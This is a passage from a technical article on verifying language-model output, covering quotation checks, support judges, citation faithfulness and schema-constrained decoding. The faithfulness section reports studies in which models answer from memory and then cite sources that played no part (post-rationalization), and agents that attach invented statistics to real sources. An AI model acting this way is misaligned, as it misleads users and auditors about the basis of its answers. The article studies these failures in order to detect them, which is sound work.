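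Removing misquotations doesn't necessarily make the remaining claims more accurate. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract statements from 2,000 climate papers, each with a supporting passage. Code discarded 1,014 of the 28,914 statements because it couldn't find the passage in the paper. A second model then judged whether the passages supported the remaining statements. Of the final statements, 98.96 percent were correct, and the figure was the same when the researchers left out the text search. Without the search, however, the final database would have included 845 statements with passages that the code couldn't find in the papers.

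Some of those 845 passages may well have been genuine. The model read the PDFs directly, while the code searched a separately converted copy, and the two versions of a page can differ.

### Genuine quotations that fail the search

The largest published test shows how a search can miss sound quotations. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, had a model read short Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. The model extracted traits such as adult size and toxicity, and gave a quotation as evidence for nearly every value. Wang then searched the database for 5,427,588 of these quotations and found 90.12 percent, leaving 536,231 without a match.

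The model probably didn't invent most of the missing quotations, because the pipeline had already searched the source text for each quotation before saving the value. It rejected about a million candidates whose quotations were not in the source, so the second search covered only quotations that had passed the first.

Some of the failures occurred because about 246,000 of the quotations came from a set of summary fields that the second search didn't cover. This particularly affected one trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade. Excluding that trait raises the match rate to 93.49 percent.

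The other cause was character escaping. The descriptions were in JSON, which uses double quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. A quotation mark inside the text therefore needs a backslash in front of it, to show that the text continues. An airline policy that reads

`Tickets marked "Flex" are refundable.`

looks like this in JSON:

`Tickets marked \"Flex\" are refundable.`

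Wang's search treated the JSON as plain text, including its backslashes. The model's quotations had no backslashes, so any quotation that contained a double quotation mark failed to match, even when the model had copied it perfectly. Decoding the JSON before searching fixes this.

Wang seems right to treat 90.12 percent as a lower bound, but doesn't count the failures due to escaping. The summary fields can explain at most 246,000 of the misses, so the cause of many of the other 290,000 is unclear. Comparing a sample of rejected quotations with the source text would be a quick way to find out. *mimeo* makes this easy by writing every quotation it removes to an audit file.

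### Copying the passage with code

Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described the copying design in April 2024 and called it Deterministic Quoting. The simplest version works as follows:

1. **Split.** Code divides the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference, such as the document's title and section number.
2. **Retrieve.** The search step passes the relevant passages to the model together with their references.
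3. **Answer.** The model writes its answer and marks each quotation with the reference of the passage.
4. **Discard.** Code deletes the quoted text that the model wrote and keeps only the reference.
5. **Look up.** Code finds the reference in the index and inserts the stored passage, which the user sees on a blue background. If the reference isn't in the index, the quotation is invalid.

Invetech compared this version with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 questions, using a private set of documents and the ChatGPT 4 model of the time. All the text on a blue background matched the source word for word, as the design ensures. Hallucinations in the rest of the answer fell from 12 to 2 percent. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90 to 92 percent, and the share of questions answered from 83 to 88 percent. Those last two gains amount to about one and three questions out of 60, so they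 could easily be chance. The test suggests that copying didn't make the answers worse.

In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) calls Deterministic Quoting a great idea but says it takes sophisticated prompts and complex code to build. In January 2025, Anthropic released a feature for Claude that handles most of the prompting and coding for the developer. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software first splits each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer and cites sentences in an internal format, and code converts each citation into the text and location of the cited sentences. A citation can cover several consecutive sentences but never less than one, so the model can't quote only part of a sentence.

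The form of the location depends on the document, and for plain text it is a range of character positions. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the citation for the first sentence runs from 0 to 20. Counting starts at 0, and the range excludes the end position. A developer can copy those 20 characters from the original file and compare them with the text Claude returned.

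For a PDF, the location is only a range of pages, so a reader still has to find the sentence on the page. The range excludes the end page. A sentence on page 5 has a start page of 5 and an end page of 6, which a program would wrongly display as "pages 5–6" if it treated the end page as part of the range. Developers can also divide a document into their own blocks, and Claude then cites the block number.

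In May 2026, Anthropic said in its documentation that these citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee covers only the validity of the pointers, so Claude may still choose the wrong sentence or cite nothing. Developers who want a source for every field of a refund record have to check for missing citations themselves. Anthropic warns that a prompt demanding only JSON may produce few citations or none.

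The model still writes the text around the quotations in both of these systems. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) removes that text too. Its system answers questions about research papers by returning only passages from the papers, so it can't misstate them, but it can pick the wrong ones. On 100 question-text pairs, human annotators had also marked about 65 percent of the words that the best model selected, and the model found about 45 percent of all the words they had marked. Choosing passages is hard for people too, and Recski and colleagues describe their own annotations as subjective.

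Copying is usually better when the builder controls both the documents and the prompt. It prevents misquotation, and with Claude the copied text doesn't add to the cost of the output. Searching is the only option for text the model has already written, such as a legal brief or a finished report. A failed search can also be a sign that the model was writing from memory. Copying removes this sign, as does restricting the model to valid IDs.

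### Accurate quotations that still mislead

Both designs can show the customer an accurate quotation that is misleading, probably most often because context is missing. Copying whole sentences keeps words like "not", but an exception may be in the next sentence. An airline that uses Claude can define blocks of text that keep each rule together with its exceptions. Larger blocks give the customer more to read, however, and Invetech prefers paragraphs because a full page is too much to take in. Code can also display the neighbouring sentences, or flag a quotation if the next sentence starts with "However" or "Except". These methods don't help when the exception is in another document.

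If the store contains both the current P-14 and the version it replaced, a quotation from either will pass. Zhang and colleagues warn that the sources behind an accurate quotation may be outdated, and their collection has a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. If the reference includes a revision date, code can compare it with a list of the versions in force. With Claude, the airline can put the date in the document's title, which comes back with every citation. The code also needs the booking date, because a customer who booked before the change may still have the old terms.

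A quotation may match more than one passage in the source. "Changes are free of charge" might appear under both domestic and international fares, and a basic search stops at the first match, so the link can take an international passenger to the domestic rules. Code can avoid this by searching only the cited section, or by counting the matches and asking the model for a longer quotation if there are several. Copying has a similar problem when two passages share a reference. Invetech gives the example of "Section 1: Introduction", which may occur in many documents. Three documents that contain the same quotation also aren't necessarily three sources that agree. *mimeo* ranks ideas by how many sources contain them, but its method for removing duplicates misses articles that several outlets have republished.

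The stored text can also differ from the page that people see. A PDF stores fragments of text with their positions, and software has to reassemble them into sentences. Hyphens at the ends of lines often cause errors. In a worked example from Anthropic, Claude cites a research paper in which "self-improvement" and "preferences" both break across lines. The extracted text has the same invisible character at both breaks. On screen, "preferences" looks right, but "self-improvement" appears as "selfimprovement", so a search for the correct spelling would fail. Deleting all hyphens from both the quotation and the source would fix the search, but it would also treat "re-sign" and "resign" as the same word.

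Some content never reaches the stored text. Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text. Recski and colleagues used a converter that replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders.

Tables are harder still, because a cell means little without its row and column headings. A refund table may come out of a PDF as "Basic Flex Refund after 24 hours None Full", and a quotation can match that line exactly without showing which fare gets the refund. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o transcribe the tables in the guidelines. Their search therefore checked table quotations against the transcription, so if GPT-4o had misread a dose, the wrong number would have passed as a verbatim quotation. In Wang's database, another language model had written all the descriptions, so even a perfect match on pet toxicity traces back only to model-generated text.

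## Checking that the source supports the claim

A quotation can match its source word for word and still be no evidence for the sentence next to it. Suppose that P-09 contains this rule:

> Flex fares are refundable up to two hours before departure.

A customer with a non-refundable Basic fare asks about a refund. The assistant replies that Basic fares are refundable up to two hours before departure, quotes the sentence about Flex fares and cites P-09. The answer passes both earlier checks because P-09 was on the list and the quotation is exact.

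Comparing a claim's words with the source's words doesn't show whether the source supports the claim. The false claim "Basic fares are refundable up to two hours before departure" shares nine of its ten words with the rule, so the formula for fuzzy quotation matching gives a similarity of 0.90. A fair paraphrase, such as "With a Flex ticket, you can still get your money back on the morning of an evening flight", shares only the word "Flex" and scores 0.07. Any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the false claim. *SurveyGraph* (2026), which describes a system for writing literature surveys, reports that comparing a sentence's meaning with the cited paper's title was also unreliable. It uses word overlap to find the sentences that need a closer look.

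### What code can still settle

Code can answer narrower questions about a claim. It can extract the numbers, dates, names and identifiers, convert each to a standard form, and look for it in the cited passage. If it had a list of the airline's fare names, it would flag the claim because "Basic" does not appear in the quoted sentence.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built checks like these into a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. The code accepts 03.11.2024 in the draft if the source has the date 2024-11-03. If the draft ends the source's identifier BF-1HTJ0 with the letter O instead of a zero, the code flags the error, which a person could easily miss.

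The test used reports with planted errors and 100 runs for each type of check. Pattern matching caught 83 percent of the false dates, numbers and identifiers. For free text, a score that combined five measures of similarity caught 72 percent of the false statements. An exact comparison should catch a changed digit, so the patterns probably failed to extract some of the values. These rates don't show how often the checks flagged correct text.

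Finding a value in the passage doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. If P-22 sets a change fee of $50 and a cancellation fee of $75, the claim "cancelling costs $50" will pass. The search can also reject a correct claim, for example when the answer has "one day" and the source has "24 hours".

A correct total may not appear in the source, because the model had to calculate it. Code can check the total by repeating the sum. For example, a fare of $210 and taxes of $30 should give a refund of $240. But the code first has to find the right numbers to add, which is easy in a record with labelled fields and hard in a paragraph.

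Formal rules also work best on labelled fields. In Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, code evaluates a logical formula over the input before the model writes a description of the damage. The input must contain either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. In the tests, the rules caught every missing item that was required. People wrote the rules by hand, so no model had to interpret them.

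Checking free text with logic takes an extra step. A model translates the source and the claim into formulas, and a solver, which is a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from given premises, looks for a proof. The proof applies to the formulas, so it is only as good as the translation. Take the sentence from P-22, "Passengers on promotional fares are not eligible for a refund after the first 24 hours." An accurate translation is:

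**IF promotional fare AND more than 24 hours, THEN no refund**

A model could easily strengthen this to:

**no refund IF AND ONLY IF promotional fare AND more than 24 hours**

A solver can prove from the second formula that passengers on every other fare get a refund whenever they cancel. The proof is valid, but P-22 contains no such rule.

A person can review the translation of a policy once and reuse it, as an airline could with coded rules like those in NOMOS. But the model also has to translate the new claims in each answer. If it uses the symbol "refund" for both "your money back" in the answer and "travel credit" in the policy, the solver can't detect the difference.

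### Asking a model for a verdict

For claims that code can't settle, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Split.** Code or a model divides the answer into claims.
2. **Pair.** Code matches each claim with the passage that it cites.
3. **Judge.** A model reads the claim and the passage and returns a verdict.
4. **Act.** Code keeps, flags or deletes the claim.

The judge can be an entailment model, which is usually a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test each statement in a draft answer against the passages it cites. It deletes the statements that fail, and a language model writes the final answer from the remaining statements and other evidence that passed the same test. A general language model can also be the judge, following written instructions and choosing from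 finer verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used four verdicts in their study of clinical guidelines: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted.

Some errors arise before the judge reads anything. "You are due a full refund, and it will reach your card within seven days" makes two claims, and P-14 may support only the first. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common problems with claims taken directly from research papers. A sentence may include the writer's own additions, which the cited paper was never meant to support. It may also describe a finding from a different perspective than the cited paper, or combine several statements.

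He and colleagues had a model rewrite each claim to fix these problems before another model searched for evidence. They tested 18 different judges on a set of 1,444 labelled citations, most of which served as training data. Rewriting improved a combined accuracy score by an average of 12 percent for small classifiers and 10 percent for generative language models. However, a rewriting model could also remove the unsupported part of a sentence, and the judge would then never check it. *GANDR* (2026), which tests a claim checker for legal answers, acknowledges a similar gap. The assessors labelled only the claims the checker had extracted, so they couldn't detect any it had dropped.

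The results also depend on the rule for pairing citations with claims. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whereas Zhang and colleagues apply it only to the nearest claim. If an answer has three sentences and one citation at the end, the judge checks all three under the first rule, but two of them count as uncited under the second.

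Judging every claim in a long report also takes a lot of work. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) verifies only the claims that could affect its assessment of a report.

A model that judges whether a source supports a claim cannot give the guarantee that a deterministic check provides. A pass means only that the model returned "supported". An entailment model can be set up to return the same result every time it gets the same input, but nobody can write down the rule it applies. Developers have only an error rate, measured on examples that people have labelled.

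### How often the judges are wrong

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages with human labels. The detection rate covers the unsupported claims, and the false positive rate covers the supported ones:

| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
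| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a research assistant | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The judges differ mainly in how strict they are. Three of them give a numerical score, and when Goo and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that these three caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three also wrongly flagged similar numbers of supported ones.

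All five judges then assessed the same set of citations from research agents. They found between about 3 and about 18 percent of the citations unsupported. The three judges with numerical scores mostly flagged different citations, with an agreement of only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 means they flagged the same ones. A support rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the name of the judge.

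The two sets of results also show that error rates don't carry over from one kind of text to another. The entailment model flagged at least three quarters of the claims in the labelled set, whether or not they had support, but only 18 percent of the agents' citations.

Newer models are better judges, but they still make many mistakes. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and web sources, many with deliberate errors. One false claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

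**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Eight models judged whether the source supported the claim. Their agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, but on a related accuracy score the margins of error of all eight overlapped. The cheapest model cost about a fiftieth as much per decision as Opus 4.6, so the most expensive judge may not be worth the price.

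People don't agree perfectly either. In a study by He and colleagues, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.75. Agreement is higher when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge one claim and its quotations. On 70 cases, the judge's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.85. Legal citations are harder to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* finds that models struggle to verify support even when they already have the right case.

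A judge can be much less reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a human audit of 300 claims that VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method, had checked against web evidence. Where the annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 97 percent of the "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of the "unsupported" ones. A system that deleted every claim marked "unsupported" would have removed many sound ones.

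The legal checker in *GANDR* was better at finding suspect claims than at classifying them. About 80 percent of its flags were justified, and it caught 87.5 percent of the claims that two annotators with legal training had questioned. But its exact verdict, such as "partial" or "miscited", matched theirs only 45.8 percent of the time. A checker like this can flag claims for a lawyer to review, but its explanation of what is wrong may well be mistaken.

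Goo and colleagues recover a limited guarantee with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Their judge gives each citation a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means weak support. A builder collects *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and chooses the share of unsupported citations that the system may miss, α. The cut-off is the score in position *k*:

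**k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up**

The code flags every citation that scores at or below the cut-off. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the labelled scores, so the code has at least a 90 percent chance of flagging it.

The guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. A cut-off based on obvious errors will miss subtle ones, so Goo and colleagues advise builders to label examples from their own field. The method also puts no limit on false positives, so with a poor judge it may catch 90 percent of errors only by flagging nearly everything.

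### Support rates in research agents

Studies in 2025 found that cited sources do not always support the claims attached to them. Rao and colleagues describe a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In medicine, Wu and colleagues found that sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven models, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). About 30 percent of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Newer models have since replaced these systems.

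The broadest 2026 comparison of models is by Onweller and colleagues. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that divide research among several agents.

| Source | System | Sample | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 frontier models | 130 queries | 39–77% |
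| *OpenBioRQ* | DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 citations | 41.2% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Qwen3.6 | 1,210 citations | 29.8% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1 | 97 citations | 4.1% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q | 20 tasks | 58.7% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | MS-Agent | 20 tasks | 28.5% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | TrajectoryKit | 20 tasks | 7.1% |

These percentages can't be compared between studies, or with those from 2025. The first two studies count only claims with a citation, while Hirsch and colleagues also count a missing citation as a failure. All three use models as judges. On a sample of 50 sentences, Hirsch and colleagues' method matched their human annotators' labels 76 percent of the time.

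Whether partial support counts makes an even bigger difference. In *OpenBioRQ*, 37.4 percent of all citations fully supported their claims, 46.7 percent partly supported them, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support therefore raises the support rate from 37 to 84 percent. With Claude Opus as the judge, 10.6 percent of citations pointed to the wrong paper.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the gap was even wider for Claude Opus 5, which attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its 658 claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported taking aspirin but didn't mention the twelfth week. When a judge searched everything the model had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent,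 so in most cases where the quotation fell short, the model had quoted too little rather than invented something. GPT-5.4 quoted enough to support 75.6 percent of its claims.

Citations seem to support their claims less often when a model searches more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls a model could make while researching a report. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 percent with a limit of 2 calls to 46 percent with 10 and 17 percent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 percent with a limit of 2 calls to 58 percent with 150. The share of working links stayed above 92 percent throughout.

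Simple code could catch some of these failures. Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit often attached a precise but invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Searching the source for the number would flag many of these cases. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of a source. Checking each citation against the list of retrieved documents would catch this.

Hirsch and colleagues also added one sentence to AI-Q's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation. Its support rate on 50 queries rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent, but the margins of error are large enough that the gain could be due to chance.

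### Correct and faithful citations

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. The model may answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as correct if the source supports the claim, and as faithful if the source also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

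The finished answer looks the same either way, so Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two apart:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document.
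4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

Wallat and colleagues added words that provide no new evidence to a document, then tested whether Command R+ would cite it. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, and its developer, Cohere, trained it to give answers with citations. It cited the altered document in 12 to 57 percent of cases, depending on where they added the words. A model that relied on the original document would have no reason to switch.

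These rates have no baseline, because the model might have cited some of the altered documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control, which was the same set of documents without the planted words. They subtracted the control rate from the planted rate:

**effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them**

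Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

| Document that received the words | Command R+, no control | Qwen2.5-7B, control subtracted |
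|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 2.9–14.8% |
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 2.1–10.8% |
| Already cited for another statement | 55% | 10.6–19.7% |

The ranges cover the four datasets. For documents that were retrieved but not cited, which Khan and Bhuyan treat as their main test, the effect was 14.0 and 14.8 percent on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on questions about other web pages.

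The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited. Khan and Bhuyan chose these documents because Qwen had cited them, and without the planted words it cited them 100 percent of the time. With the planted words, it cited them in 79 to 90 percent of cases, if a citation anywhere in the new answer counts. That high rate therefore does not show widespread post-rationalization. The table avoids this problem by counting only citations for the planted statement.

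The control doesn't explain why Command R+ had a much higher rate in the main test, where the control rate is zero by design because removing the words restores the original input. One difference is that Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the model repeated the original statement, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time. But the rate would still have been at least 36 percent even if none of the excluded cases had shown the effect. Differences in the model, the prompt or the length of the planted text could each account for the rest.

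Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model that cites the altered document may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents, since the altered document now contains the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this was the better explanation.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing can be separate from answering. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) swapped internal signals between two runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence than expected. The model was small and answered simple factual questions, so larger models may work differently.

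Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was detectably more faithful than the original, and one was slightly worse. The test could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points. Every agent received the same fixed documents, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit when agents search for themselves.

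Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the citation is for. A customer who only wants to confirm the refund rule needs a correct citation, and how the model arrived at the answer makes no difference to her. Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters more in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and readers may struggle to judge for themselves whether a source supports a claim. It also matters to an auditor who uses citations to find out which document caused a wrong answer.

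If the airline's model answers refund questions from memory, it may keep giving the old rule after the airline updates P-14, while citing the new version. According to Wallat and colleagues, if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its answer or stop relying on that document. The airline can test this by replacing "24 hours" with "48 hours" in a test copy of P-14, asking the same question again, and having code check which number the model gives.

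## Enforcing a schema on structured output

The refund record goes to a program instead of a reader, and most programs can't cope with a missing field or an amount written out in words. A schema for this record could look as follows in JSON Schema, the usual language for the purpose:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "booking":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
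    "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "CAD", "JPY"]}
  },
  "required": ["booking", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last two entries are easy to forget. In JSON Schema, every field is optional unless "required" lists it, so an empty record would pass without that line. Extra fields are also allowed unless "additionalProperties" is false.

### Validating a finished record

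Code can check a record after the model has written it, in four steps:

1. **Parse.** A parser turns the text into fields and values. It rejects the output if a brace is missing, or if the model has put "Here is the record" in front.
2. **Check fields and types.** All three fields have to be there, and the amount has to be a number. `"240.00"` in quotation marks is text, so it fails.
3. **Check allowed values.** A negative amount fails, and so does the currency "dollars".
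4. **Check relations between fields.** An amount in yen has to be a whole number, for example, because the yen has no cents.

JSON Schema can express the yen rule as an if-then condition, but it can't add numbers. If the record also listed the fare and the taxes, ordinary code would have to check that they add up to the amount. That code should count in whole cents, because most programming languages store 0.1 and 0.2 as approximations, so their sum is not exactly 0.3.

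Patterns in a schema often accept more than they appear to. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives a schema for calendar entries in which a date is four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, which would accept 2026-99-99. Many parsers also silently keep the last value when a field occurs twice, so the validator may accept one value while another program reads the other.

Parsers can also be stricter than necessary. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence (a line of three backticks above and below it). A strict parser rejects this, although code can remove the fence without changing the record. Code can probably also convert `"240.00"` to a number safely, but it can't safely guess a missing currency.

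### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a model from generating invalid tokens, whereas validation can only accept or reject finished output. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text that fits the schema. Before each new token, the software determines which tokens the grammar allows next. It then masks all the others by setting their probability to zero, so the model can only generate an allowed token.

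The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the software divides each of them by their sum. If *P*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, the new probability is:

**P′(t) = P(t) ÷ Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not**

Here *Z* is the sum of *P* over all allowed tokens. A token is allowed if at least one valid record starts with the text so far plus that token. Suppose the model has just written `"currency": "` and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "USD", 0.30 to the dollar sign and 0.10 to "CAD". The schema rules out the dollar sign, so *Z* is 0.70, and the probabilities of "USD" and "CAD" rise to 0.86 and 0.14. The token "US" would also be allowed, because "D" can follow.

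Some systems enforce only JSON syntax, a feature OpenAI calls JSON mode. The output parses but may have the wrong fields. On a set of 100 examples, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing the full schema worked significantly better than enforcing only the syntax, which worked better than no constraint.

Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. Where the schema leaves only one way to continue, such as the rest of a field name, the software can fill in the text without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on simple schemas, the open-source framework Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Another framework, Outlines, took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to process each new schema.

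### Masking and rejection give different answers

The older way to get valid output is rejection sampling, in which the model generates text without constraints and code discards each output that breaks the schema until one fits. Masking doesn't give the same results as rejection sampling.

Suppose the schema allows only "Basic Saver" and "Flex" in the refund record's fare field. The model writes "Flex" 10 percent of the time and starts with "Basic" the other 90 percent. After "Basic", it writes "Saver" 10 percent of the time and otherwise writes "Economy", which the schema doesn't allow.

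With masking, both first tokens are allowed, so the model still starts with "Basic" 90 percent of the time. The mask then forces it to continue with "Saver". With rejection, most of the outputs that start with "Basic" end up in the bin:

**share of "Basic Saver" = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.47**

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share with masking | Share with rejection |
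|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 47% |
| Flex | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% | 53% |

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example. A model writes strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the grammar accepts 17 of them. Only one of these, 00000, starts with a zero. With masking, the model starts with a zero half the time and must then complete 00000, so this string has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17.

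The mask only tests whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. To match rejection sampling, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without the mask from there, ends with valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the same point in general form. This chance is usually impossible to calculate exactly because it depends on every possible continuation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes methods that estimate it from repeated samples.

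Rejection isn't necessarily better. In the fare example, it would discard 81 percent of the outputs and need about five attempts per record. Neither method returns "Basic Economy", which the model would write most often without the constraint. With rejection, the airline could at least log the discarded outputs and see that its list may be missing a fare, whereas masking leaves no such outputs to log.

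Masked generation may also never finish, because the mask does not steer the model towards the end of the output. The model can keep opening lists inside lists while every step remains valid. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the limit on output length from 512 to 4,096 tokens for several masking methods, and the share of outputs that fitted their schemas hardly changed. That share remained well below 100 percent for every method and model, although some methods always produced correct JSON syntax. The refund record has no nested lists, but JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between fields, so even a flat record can go on forever unless the grammar limits this whitespace.

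### Schemas that the frameworks can't enforce

JSON Schema has dozens of features, and frameworks differ in how many they enforce. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks on thousands of real schemas from a collection of 9,558, and measured three things:

- **Declared coverage** is the share of schemas that the framework accepts without an error.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the output then fitted the schema.
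- **The compliance rate** is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it estimates how far a developer can trust a framework once it has accepted a schema.

The results below are for function-call schemas, which are mostly simple, and for a set of hard schemas from GitHub. The first row is the model without constraints.

| Framework | Function calls: empirical coverage | Function calls: compliance | Hard: declared coverage | Hard: empirical coverage | Hard: compliance |
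|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Llama.cpp | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Outlines | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

On simple schemas, the choice of framework hardly matters. On hard ones, OpenAI rejected 91 percent of the schemas, but its output complied with all those it accepted. The open-source frameworks accepted far more, but their output often violated them. Gemini, the sixth framework, accepted fewer than 1 percent. For a verification layer, rejecting a schema at the start is better than violating it later, because the developer finds out about the problem before any customer does.

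The comparison isn't entirely even. The open-source frameworks ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI used its own. Each schema also had a limit of 40 seconds for processing and 40 seconds for generation, and Outlines had low compliance mainly because it ran out of time.

Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source frameworks on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to process schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid records through in 38. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 and let invalid records through in just one. XGrammar evidently accepted many rules that it didn't enforce. Frameworks can also block valid records, as XGrammar did in 5 categories and Llama.cpp in 18.

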